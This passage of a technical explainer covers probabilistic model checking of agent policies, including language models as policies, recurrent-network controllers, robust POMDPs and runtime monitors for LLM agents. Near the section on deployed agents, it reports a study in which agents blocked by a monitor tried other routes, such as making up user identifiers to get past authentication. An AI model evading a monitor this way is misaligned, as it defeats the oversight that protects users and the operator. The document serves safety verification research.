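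The interval for the probability of ever falling into a hole is [0, 1]. An agent that always goes up never leaves the top row, which has no holes. An agent that always goes left slides up and down the left column until it falls into the hole at the bottom. Neither agent needs observations, so even an analysis that accounts for poor sensors cannot narrow this interval.

### Checking one policy

The two-door example with unlimited readings also has the interval [0, 1]. Suppose that a trained agent takes readings until one side leads by two and then opens the other door. If the hazard is on the left, let x₁, x₀ and x₋₁ be the probabilities of meeting it when "left" is ahead by one, level or behind by one. Then

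x₁ = 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · x₀
x₀ = 0.8 · x₁ + 0.2 · x₋₁
x₋₁ = 0.8 · x₀ + 0.2 · 1

The solution is x₀ = 1/17, or about 0.059, and by symmetry the value is the same if the hazard is on the right. This agent meets a limit of 0.1, although the interval alone was not enough to establish this.

Every finite-state controller leads to a system of this kind, because the controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain over pairs ⟨s, n⟩ of a state and a memory node. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a pair as

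V(⟨s, n⟩) = R(⟨s, n⟩) + Σ T(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) · V(⟨s′, n′⟩)

where R is the expected reward of the next step and T is the transition probability of the chain. For a reachability query, the tool instead fixes the value at 1 for target pairs and at 0 for pairs that cannot reach the target. The other values then have a unique solution.

With |S| states and |N| memory nodes, the system has at most |S| · |N| unknowns. Standard elimination solves it in roughly (|S| · |N|)³ operations, which is polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller, without searching over beliefs or policies.

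The tool can also skip pairs that the agent never reaches. It starts from the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds the possible successors and repeats. This works even if the policy is a large neural network, because the tool needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used this procedure on five small open language models. In each prompt, they described the task and the current state and asked for one action. A parser turned the answer into an action, or substituted a default action if it could not read the answer. The models had no memory of earlier prompts, and with fixed random seeds they gave the same answer each time a state recurred. Storm then computed the probability of a failure in three environments. For comparison,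 they also checked neural network policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Falls in (Frozen Lake) | Runs out of fuel (Taxi) | Goes bankrupt (Stock Market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

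These results are exact, not estimates from sample runs. The models received the full state in Frozen Lake and Stock Market. In Taxi, the prompt gave only the car's position and fuel level, leaving out the passenger.

Four of the models did hardly better on the lake than an agent that moves at random, which falls into a hole with probability about 0.986. Mistral got a perfect score by going up every time. Its Markov chain has only four states and ten transitions, and no other policy on this grid produces such a chain. Mistral never leaves the top row, so it avoids the holes but also never reaches the goal, and a buyer who checked only the probability of falling in would have picked a useless agent.

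The verdict applies to the combination of prompt, language model, seed and parser. In Taxi, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers, so part of its safe result comes from the default action. A deployed model that samples its answers at random would be a different policy from the seeded one.

Querying the models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while the reinforcement learning policy took less than a second.

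### Policies written into network weights

The models in that experiment had at most about seven billion parameters, and newer models do far better on the same lake. In a 2026 experiment, Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the PRISM code of an environment and asked them to write every weight of a small neural network that would act in it. These networks were not trained, saw the full state and had no memory. Storm computed their success probabilities to within a small numerical error.

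Gross compared each network's success probability with Pmax. In all 18 runs, across three environments, two language models and three seeds, the first network came within 0.0001 of Pmax before the language model had received any feedback. On Frozen Lake, its success probability was 0.822. Without Pmax, someone might send such a network back for more training because it fails about 18% of the time. Even when the interval is too wide to certify an agent, its upper bound can be used to judge how much the agent could still improve.

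Changing an agent can invalidate an earlier check. Under a harder requirement, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network satisfied this with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to correct states in which the network had not chosen an optimal action. The share of states with an optimal action rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell from 1 to 0. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network in one round.

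Accuracy is misleading here because it counts states that the taxi never enters, while one wrong action on its route can break the requirement. In the simpler task of completing two jobs, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still succeeded with probability 1.

A verification result for these networks applies only to the task that was checked. All six that Gross tested completed two jobs with probability 1. When the task required a third job, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two had probability 0 of success. The original check had not covered the states after the second job.

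### Why memory makes the chain too large

A policy without memory gives a Markov chain with no more states than the environment. An agent that sees only part of the state usually needs memory, and trained agents often get it from a recurrent neural network. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with each observation. (This is the network's internal memory, not the hidden state of the POMDP.)

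Each history can lead to different numbers, so the chain may branch at every step without its branches ever merging. A computer stores the numbers with limited precision, so the set of memory nodes is finite, but this hardly helps because twelve 32-bit numbers can take more than 10^115 combinations of values.

For a language model agent, the memory is the text in its context window. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^4505 possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

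Checking even a few tokens can take hours. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, which builds a Markov chain of the texts that a model might write after a given opening. In one test, it kept only the most likely next tokens at each step, stopping when their total probability reached 0.8 or it had 15 of them. For five tokens from Mistral 7B, the chain had about 260,000 states. It took more than six hours to generate and another seven to build and check.

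The tool sends all the tokens it leaves out to a dead end, so the probability it computes for an event is a lower bound on the model's true probability. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each step, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, is left after five steps. In a two-token test on Gemma 2B, the computed probability that the text leaned towards male terms fell from 0.005 when the tool could keep up to 32,000 tokens per step to 0.004 when it could keep nine.

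### Replacing the network with a controller

One way around the size of the chain is to build a finite-state controller that imitates the network and check the controller instead. CPLUS does this for planners, as described above. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, do it for recurrent networks:

1. Insert a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into B values, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3^B memory nodes, or 27 for B = 3.
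2. Run the modified network on the POMDP and record how it moves between these nodes.
3. Build a controller from the records and check it with a model checker.
4. If it fails, use the counterexample to decide whether to add memory nodes or to retrain the network.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the same loop. Like CPLUS, it can fail even when a suitable controller exists.

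Hudák and colleagues apply the idea to larger models with a tool called Lexpop. It trains a recurrent network on fast simulations of the POMDP, extracts a controller that can randomize its choice of actions, and uses Storm to compute the controller's exact value. The extraction treats the network as a black box, so it also works for other kinds of policy. The researchers report that the controllers often perform about as well as the networks, and that Lexpop outperforms existing solvers on problems with large state spaces.

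In both methods, the agent sees only observations and the guarantee is exact, but it applies only to the extracted controller. The network may act differently after a history that the extraction did not cover. A designer can avoid this problem by deploying the controller instead of the network. A buyer who receives a finished network gains less, because the network may be unsafe even if the controller is safe.

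### Estimating the risk from samples

Simulation works for any agent that someone can run, including a recurrent network or a language model. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent runs needed to estimate a probability with error at most ε and confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.01 at 99% confidence requires about 26,500 runs, however large the network is. The result is statistical, and it covers only hazards that occur before the simulation stops. Rare hazards need many more runs: showing with 99% confidence that a hazard has a probability below one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure. Simulation could also easily miss a failure that depends on one rare sequence of observations, which an exact check would find.

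Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use sampling to answer a different question. Suppose that an agent is next to an obstacle. Whether it moves into the obstacle can depend on its memory, and so on how it got there. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share of possible memories that would make the agent take the wrong action:

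1. During training, record the true state of the environment together with the network's hidden state.
2. Train a classifier to recognise which hidden states can occur in which state of the environment.
3. For the situation of interest, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Count how many of them lead to the wrong action.

The agents saw only part of the state, though the method uses the full state to train the classifier. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence. Marzari and Marchesini tested ten policies on each task and compared the estimates with exact values from a slower method, which computes the share for the hidden states the classifier accepts. They also tried drawing hidden states without a classifier.

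| Navigation grid | Estimated share of wrong actions | Stated error | Exact computation | Without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.42% | 1.0% | 1.43% | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.37% | 1.05% | 13.01% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.79% | 2.61% | No result in 45 minutes | 4.94% |

RNN-ProVe needed less than a tenth of a second for each estimate, while the exact method took almost four minutes on the smallest grid and more than 17 minutes on the next. The classifier matters because most random hidden states could never arise, as the last column shows, and the network's behaviour in them is irrelevant. In a second task, where two agents had to push a box together, the estimated share was between 1% and 2%.

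On the largest grid, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than 3%. The error bound also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on randomly drawn hidden states as on its test data.

More importantly, these percentages are not collision probabilities, because they weight every possible memory equally, however rarely the agent has it, and leave out how likely the agent is to get into the situation at all. A share of 13% could go with a very low or a very high probability of colliding during a run, so these figures are not comparable with Pmin, Pmax or a limit on P [F collision]. They are more useful for finding situations in which a policy is unreliable, and on the 8 × 8 grid they pointed to particular squares near the obstacles.

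### How far such checks have reached deployed agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language model agents. Only one used a probabilistic model such as a Markov chain or an MDP. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, and no study applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that can take hundreds of actions.

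The review's count is somewhat too low. It omits the 2025 experiments with language models as policies, and Dantas and colleagues report that a repeated search found eleven eligible studies they had missed. AgentGuard, a tool outside their 38 studies, learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs and applies probabilistic model checking to it. But a few more studies would not change the overall conclusion.

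Tools that check an agent before it runs can be fast if its workflow is fixed in advance. AgentProof checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule about human approval. But most deployed agents choose their next steps as they run, so there is no complete graph to check.

Runtime monitoring, which checks each action just before the agent takes it, is the only approach that the review found in production. Meta uses one such system, LlamaFirewall. But monitors give guarantees for single actions or short sequences, not for a whole run. To look further ahead, ProbGuard, the only probabilistic system in the review, learns a Markov chain from earlier runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. In driving simulations, it gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by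 65% while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks.

In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor that blocked single actions stopped up to 94% of unsafe ones, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as making up user identifiers to get past authentication. The study covered two open models and one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its exact figures.

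These agents changed their behaviour in response to the monitor, so their behaviour without it would have been a poor guide to their behaviour with it. A bound over all policies avoids this problem if the model includes the monitor, because Pmax then covers every detour the agent could take. But someone would first have to model the whole transaction system, including false identifiers, and keep the model small enough for a tool to analyse.

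### Trusting nothing, or checking again

A bound over all policies requires no trust in the agent or its supplier, as long as the agent's sensors and actions match the model. The main objection is that such bounds are often too wide to be useful. An agent that can do useful work can usually also do harm, and Pmax is a maximum over all policies, including ones that no sensible training process would produce, such as going left until the agent falls into a hole.

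Checking one policy excludes those possibilities and gives a single number, which can be far below Pmax. But the check requires access to the policy, and its result becomes invalid when the policy changes. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) treats two policies as indistinguishable if they produce identical Markov chains. If a retrained agent passes this test, the old result still holds. For an agent without memory, the test means comparing its choices in every state that the old agent could reach. The weights do not matter, so reordering a network's neurons without changing its outputs does not affect the result. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee the same result, as shown by the taxi whose probability went from 1 to 0.

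This is more serious when a check takes longer. Checking the small reinforcement learning policies above took at most five seconds, so a developer could repeat the check after every update. But it took hours, even on a tiny grid, for a language model that reasons at length before each action.

A designer can sometimes get a useful bound over all policies by limiting what the agent can do. In the two-door example with unlimited readings, suppose a lock keeps both doors closed until one side leads by at least two readings, then releases only the door less likely to hide the hazard. Whenever the agent can open a door, the probability that the hazard is behind it is at most 1/17. Pmax therefore falls from 1 to 1/17. This equals the risk found earlier for the careful agent, but it now bounds the risk for every agent. Only the lock has to be verified, which is much simpler than verifying a neural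 network.

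## What happens to a guarantee when the model is wrong

A bound such as Pmax [F hazard] = 0.896 is a theorem about a POMDP. It applies to a real agent only if the POMDP describes the agent's sensors, actions and surroundings correctly. Some modelling errors merely make a bound looser, while others can make it false. The direction depends on the kind of error:

| How reality differs from the model | True Pmax | True Pmin |
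|---|---|---|
| The agent observes more | Same or higher | Same or lower |
| The agent observes less | Same or lower | Same or higher |
| The agent has an extra action | Same or higher | Same or lower |
| The probabilities are different | Either way | Either way |
| The environment has extra states | Either way | Either way |

### Why extra information only widens the interval

Suppose two POMDPs have the same states, actions and probabilities, but the agent's observations are more detailed in the second. This means some function f recovers the first POMDP's observation from the second's, with obs(s) = f(obs′(s)) for every state s.

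An agent in the second POMDP can follow any policy for the first by applying f to each observation, and it then meets the hazard with the same probability. Every probability achievable in the first POMDP is therefore achievable in the second, so Pmax cannot fall and Pmin cannot rise. The same argument works for Rmax and Rmin.

An unmodelled side channel can therefore break a safety bound. In the two-door example with three readings, the claim P≤0.9 [F hazard] is true because Pmax is 0.896. Suppose that the real agent can also feel a draught, which independently indicates the hazard's side with probability 0.9. To meet the hazard, it can follow the readings when all three agree and the draught when they don't. All three readings are correct with probability 0.512, and they disagree with probability 0.48, so the agent succeeds with probability

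0.512 + 0.48 · 0.9 = 0.944

The looser bound from the fully observable MDP survives, because that agent already sees everything a sensor could reveal about the state.

Even the MDP bound assumes that the agent cannot foresee chance events. On Frozen Lake, the bound on falling into a hole within two moves was 2/9. If the agent could predict the random number generator that decides which way it slips, it could choose moves that were certain to take it into a hole within two moves.

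A designer looking for one good policy faces the opposite risk. The policy may fail if it relies on a sensor the robot lacks, but it still works if the robot has extra sensors. If a modeller is unsure whether the agent has some sensor, the safe choice is to include it when bounding an untrusted agent and to leave it out when designing a policy.

### Several agents with separate views

Suppose two intruders sit in separate rooms, and each sees a random bit on a screen. A vault opens only if each enters the bit shown in the other room. If both guess at random, they succeed with probability 1/4. If they agree beforehand that each will enter the bit on their own screen, they succeed whenever the two bits are equal, which happens with probability 1/2. No plan does better, because neither intruder has any information about the other's bit.

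A POMDP has only one agent, but it can still give a bound for the pair. The modeller pools the observations by replacing the intruders with a single agent that sees both screens and enters both bits. This agent can follow any pair of separate policies by ignoring one screen when choosing each bit, so its maximum is a sound upper bound for the pair. Here the bound is 1, twice the true maximum of 1/2, but it would still hold if the intruders had a hidden radio link, whereas the tighter bound would not.

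*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic, a logic for several agents. Its formulas state that a group of agents can make an event happen with at least a given probability, whatever the other agents do. In the paper's example, two companies share a river, and at each step each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If the water quality is normal, it becomes high at the next step with probability 1 if both companies treat their wastewater, and with probability 0.5 if only one does. One company alone can therefore guarantee high quality with probability 0.5, and the two together can guarantee it with probability 1.

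When agents see only part of the state and can remember everything, no algorithm can check all such formulas, even in systems without randomness. Berthon and colleagues therefore limit the agents' memory. They also let the transition probabilities differ from their assumed values by up to ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, the single company's guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.4. They show that the resulting problem is in a complexity class one level above NP when group policies are deterministic.

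Pooling needs no such limit, because any sound POMDP upper bound on the pooled agent covers the whole group with unlimited memory.

Planning with pooled observations is unsafe because agents with separate views may be unable to carry out the plan. Finding the best separate policies is NEXP-complete even for two agents, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* (Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu, 2023) examines the common shortcut of having each agent assume that the others see what it sees.

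In an example from Carr and colleagues, two cars approach a crosswalk, one behind the other, and a pedestrian moves on and off it with probability p at each step. Each driver estimates p and plans for both cars, but controls only one. For a single car just before the crosswalk, the best action changes from going to stopping as p rises past 0.5. If the front driver's estimate is 0.6 and the rear driver's is 0.4, the front car may stop when the rear driver expects it to go. To measure the effect of these wrong estimates, Carr and colleagues combine what each driver would do with the true value of p and check the resulting Markov chain. For three agents on a grid, with 187,522 states in total, this check took 100 seconds.

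### When the probabilities are uncertain

People usually estimate a model's probabilities from data or expert judgement. If the sensor in the two-door example is correct with probability q, then with three readings

Pmax = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

The maximum probability of meeting the hazard is 0.844 for q = 0.75, 0.896 for q = 0.8 and 0.939 for q = 0.85. The claim that no agent meets the hazard with probability above 0.9 fails once q exceeds about 0.804, so a sensor slightly better than its data sheet states would make it false.

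A robust POMDP replaces each exact probability distribution with a set of possible ones. An imaginary player called nature then picks from these sets. Whether nature helps or opposes the agent depends on the question:

- To bound an untrusted agent, nature should make the hazard as likely as possible, just as the agent might. If q can be anything from 0.75 to 0.85, the bound is 0.939. With a finite list of candidate models, the analyst can compute Pmax for each and take the highest.
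- To design a reliable policy, nature should work against the agent. The designer wants the policy whose worst result over all the models is best. This is harder because one policy has to work in every model.

### Fixed and changing models

The result can also depend on whether nature must choose once or may change its choice during the run. Suppose a machine tosses a coin twice. Nature sets the probability of heads to either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent sees the first result before predicting the second.

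- If nature chooses once, the agent should predict a repeat of the first result, which is correct with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- If nature can choose again after the first toss, the first result is no guide to the second. The agent can guarantee only 0.5, by predicting at random.
- If nature can also wait for the agent's prediction before choosing again, it can make the prediction wrong with probability 0.9, so the agent can guarantee only 0.1.

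Bovy, Suilen and colleagues prove in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) that these assumptions can change the optimal value of a robust POMDP. They call the degree to which nature must keep to its earlier choices "stickiness". In certain fully observable robust MDPs, the value is the same whether nature's choices are fixed or can change, because the best policy can act the same way each time it returns to a state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. An agent with memory may act differently on a second visit, and nature can exploit this if its choices can change.

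A changing nature can do everything a fixed one can, so a guarantee against it also covers the fixed case. But the guarantee may be far too pessimistic. For example, if a robot doesn't know where a rock is, a changing nature could move the rock at every step.

The contest between agent and nature is a partially observable stochastic game. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that robust POMDPs and such games are equivalent if nature chooses independently for each state and action, and each set of distributions it chooses from is a polytope, such as one given by intervals. A polytope has finitely many corners, and nature can produce any distribution in it by choosing among the corners at random, so nature needs only finitely many moves. Researchers can therefore use algorithms for these games on robust POMDPs, but problems that are undecidable for ordinary POMDPs remain undecidable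 for robust ones.

### Testing a policy against the worst model

Evaluating even one fixed policy is harder in a robust POMDP than in an ordinary one, because it requires finding the probabilities nature could choose that are worst for that policy. Simulation alone is not enough, because it requires choosing which model to simulate. *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025) turns the problem into an MDP. Since the agent's policy is fixed, only nature has choices left, and solving the MDP gives the policy's worst-case value.

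The same study found that a solver can find the optimal policy for some test problems while considering only a limited set of nature's options, so a method could do well on them without being robust to a more capable nature. The study introduced three benchmarks designed to rule out this shortcut, and its experiments confirmed that assuming a naive nature fails on them. It also adapted two upper bounds from ordinary POMDPs, which limit how far a given policy can fall short of the best one.

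For finite-state controllers, *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) evaluates the usual Markov chain of states and memory nodes, but with uncertain probabilities. This gives a sound upper bound on the controller's worst-case expected cost. The bound can be too high because the evaluation allows the probabilities for the same state to differ between memory nodes.

### One controller for 131,000 models

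Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, assume that nature chooses once. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations, one of which is the true model. Their algorithm, RFPG, looks for a finite-state controller that does well in all of them. It alternates between two steps:

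1. PAYNT finds the model in which the current controller does worst. It merges the transitions that several models share, so it does not have to check the models one by one.
2. RFPG adjusts the controller's probabilities to improve its value in that model, using ten steps of gradient ascent.

In a small example, a robot has to get past an obstacle that may be in any of three places. A controller designed for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. RFPG found a controller with two memory nodes that has at most about a 2% probability of hitting the obstacle in all three cases.

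A larger obstacle problem has about 12,000 models. Because the competing methods could not handle them all, Galesloot and colleagues gave every method a random subset of ten, then tested the resulting policies on the full set. Higher values are better:

| How the policy was found | Worst value on the ten models | Worst value on all models |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy designed for one model | −180 | −284 |
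| Gradient ascent on the average of the ten | −173 | −230 |
| RFPG on the ten models | −149 | −220 |
| RFPG on all models | Not reported | −206 |

The second method combines the models into a single POMDP, with the model's index as a hidden part of the state. Van der Vegt and colleagues use the same construction for multi-environment MDPs. It works well when the target probability is 1, because the average success probability across the models can be 1 only if it is 1 in every model. For lower thresholds, the average can meet the threshold even when one model falls well below it. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 in nine models and 0.5 in the tenth averages 0.941.

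On the largest benchmark, with about 131,000 models, the best competing method reached 64% of RFPG's value after an hour. But RFPG does not always find the best policy. On a network benchmark, one competitor did 7% better, and on another problem, running RFPG on ten models gave a 23% better result than running it on all 1,600. PAYNT computes the worst value of the controller RFPG returns over the whole set of models, so the controller does no worse than that value as long as the true model is in the set. In AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot notes that the results come from simulated, discrete environments.

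Such sets of models can also describe disagreement among experts. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) shows that any such finite set can be rewritten so that the models differ only in transitions and rewards, or only in observations and rewards. A method for uncertain sensors can therefore also handle uncertain transitions, once the models have been rewritten in this way.

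### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

All of these methods require a bound on the model's error in advance. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues instead start with a policy and an acceptable loss of value, and ask how large the error in the sensor model can be before the policy loses more than that.

Let Z₀(o | a, s′) be the assumed probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′. For an error size δ, the true sensor may be any Z′ with

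|Z′(o | a, s′) − Z₀(o | a, s′)| ≤ δ for all o, a and s′

Increasing δ adds possible sensors without removing any, so the policy's worst value can only stay the same or fall. A single cut-off therefore separates acceptable errors from larger, unacceptable ones, and the algorithm finds it by bisection. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and computes the worst value at the midpoint. If the loss is acceptable, the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and otherwise the new upper end. After 24 rounds, the interval is shorter than 10^−7, and the algorithm returns the lower end, where the loss is acceptable.

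How hard each round is depends on what the error may depend on:

- In the "sticky" variant, it depends only on the action and the state. The same unknown probability appears in many parts of the Markov chain, so the algorithm cannot choose the worst value for each part separately. The problem is NP-hard, and the known upper limit on the running time is exponential in the number of unknown probabilities.
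- In the "non-sticky" variant, the error may also depend on the history. Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to let it depend on the controller's current memory node. The algorithm can then find the worst error for each pair of state and node separately, which takes polynomial time when the horizon is finite or future rewards are discounted.

The non-sticky variant allows every error the sticky variant allows, and more, so its answer is never larger and is safe to use in both cases.

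In the main case study, a rover can take a short corridor that may contain impassable sand, or a longer route that is always open. Its sensors measure the size and texture of the grains. Sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular. If the designers accept a 20% loss of value, the non-sticky method finds that the observation probabilities may be off by up to 0.2. In 10,000 simulated runs with the worst such sensor, the rover took the long route more often when the corridor was passable, but still arrived. When the corridor was impassable, it drove in and got stuck more often.

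A simplified version shows the difference between the variants. Suppose the sand is large and angular, and so impassable. The rover enters the corridor if it correctly measures "large" and then wrongly reads "smooth", or if it wrongly measures "small" and then correctly reads "angular". A non-sticky error can make "smooth" more likely in the first case and "angular" more likely in the second, while a sticky error must use the same probabilities in both. For a 10% loss of value, the tolerated error is 0.1006 in the non-sticky variant and 0.1078 in the sticky one.

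Tolerance to model error varies widely between problems. In the tiger problem, an error of 0.0031 can reduce the policy's value by 5%. The non-sticky method handled a model with 16,385 states in about half an hour, but the sticky method ran out of memory on a tiger model with 14 states.

These figures apply to one policy at a time. The same reasoning about larger errors applies to a bound over all policies, but each round of bisection would require computing Pmax for a whole set of POMDPs. In the two-door example, the formula for Pmax shows directly that the claim P≤0.9 [F hazard] fails if the sensor's accuracy increases by more than 0.004.

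### Actions and states outside the model

In the method of Kraske and colleagues, an observation that has probability 0 in the model stays at 0. Their controllers also have no instructions for such observations, so a rover that received one in practice would have no defined next step.

If the model omits an action that the agent can take, the true Pmax is at least the computed value and the true Pmin is at most the computed value, because all the old policies remain available. The error can be as large as the range from 0 to 1 allows. If the agent in the two-door example can open both doors at once, Pmax rises from 0.896 to 1.

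States omitted from the model can make the true probabilities higher or lower than the computed ones. Suppose that the sensor is broken with probability 0.1 and then gives random readings, which the agent cannot tell from normal ones. With three readings, Pmax falls to 0.9 · 0.896 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.856, so the safety bound still holds. But Pmin rises from 0.104 to 0.144, so a careful agent is less safe than the model predicts. If instead the sensor works, but with probability 0.1 the hazard has escaped and will meet the agent whichever door the agent opens, Pmax rises to 0.9 · 0.896 + 0.1 = 0.906, and the claim P≤0.9 is false.

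No query can reveal such omissions, because the answer depends only on the model. If two real systems have the same model, every query gives the same answer for both, even if one has a third door that the modeller never noticed.

### What data can establish about a model

Other ways of assessing an agent have the same problem. A simulator also leaves things out, and its assumptions may be scattered through thousands of lines of code. A POMDP lists its states, actions, observations and probabilities, so other people can examine them. This is why Bork and colleagues could find the errors in the published maze and cryptographers' models.

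If a log contains even one step that the model gives probability 0, the model is wrong. Testers can also use data to confirm the model's probabilities to within a margin, provided they know the true state during the tests. Measuring the two-door sensor's accuracy to within 0.004 with 99% confidence takes about 166,000 readings by Hoeffding's inequality.

When a model has many unknown probabilities, all their margins must hold at once. Measuring each of 100 probabilities with 99.99% confidence is enough for 99% confidence overall, because the chance that at least one margin is wrong is at most 100 · 0.01% = 1%. With a margin of 0.01, this takes about 49,500 observations per probability, compared with 26,500 for a single probability at 99% confidence. The analyst can use the resulting intervals in a robust POMDP. Any sound bound computed from it then holds with 99% confidence, if the model's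 structure is right and conditions have not changed since the tests.

Rare events are hard to rule out by testing, and they can make a long run dangerous. If 10,000 independent trials of an action never produce some outcome, its probability is below about 0.046% with 99% confidence. But an outcome with that probability at each step would occur at least once in 1,000 steps with probability 37%.

Statistics cannot rule out a missing action in this way, because the agent decides when to use it. A million runs in which no agent opened both doors give no bound on how often an agent that is trying to reach the hazard would open both. Skilled testers may find a missing action and so refute the model, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Engineers can instead enforce the list of actions, for example by routing the agent's commands through a gateway that blocks any command not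 in the model. They must then verify the gateway and ensure that the agent cannot bypass it.
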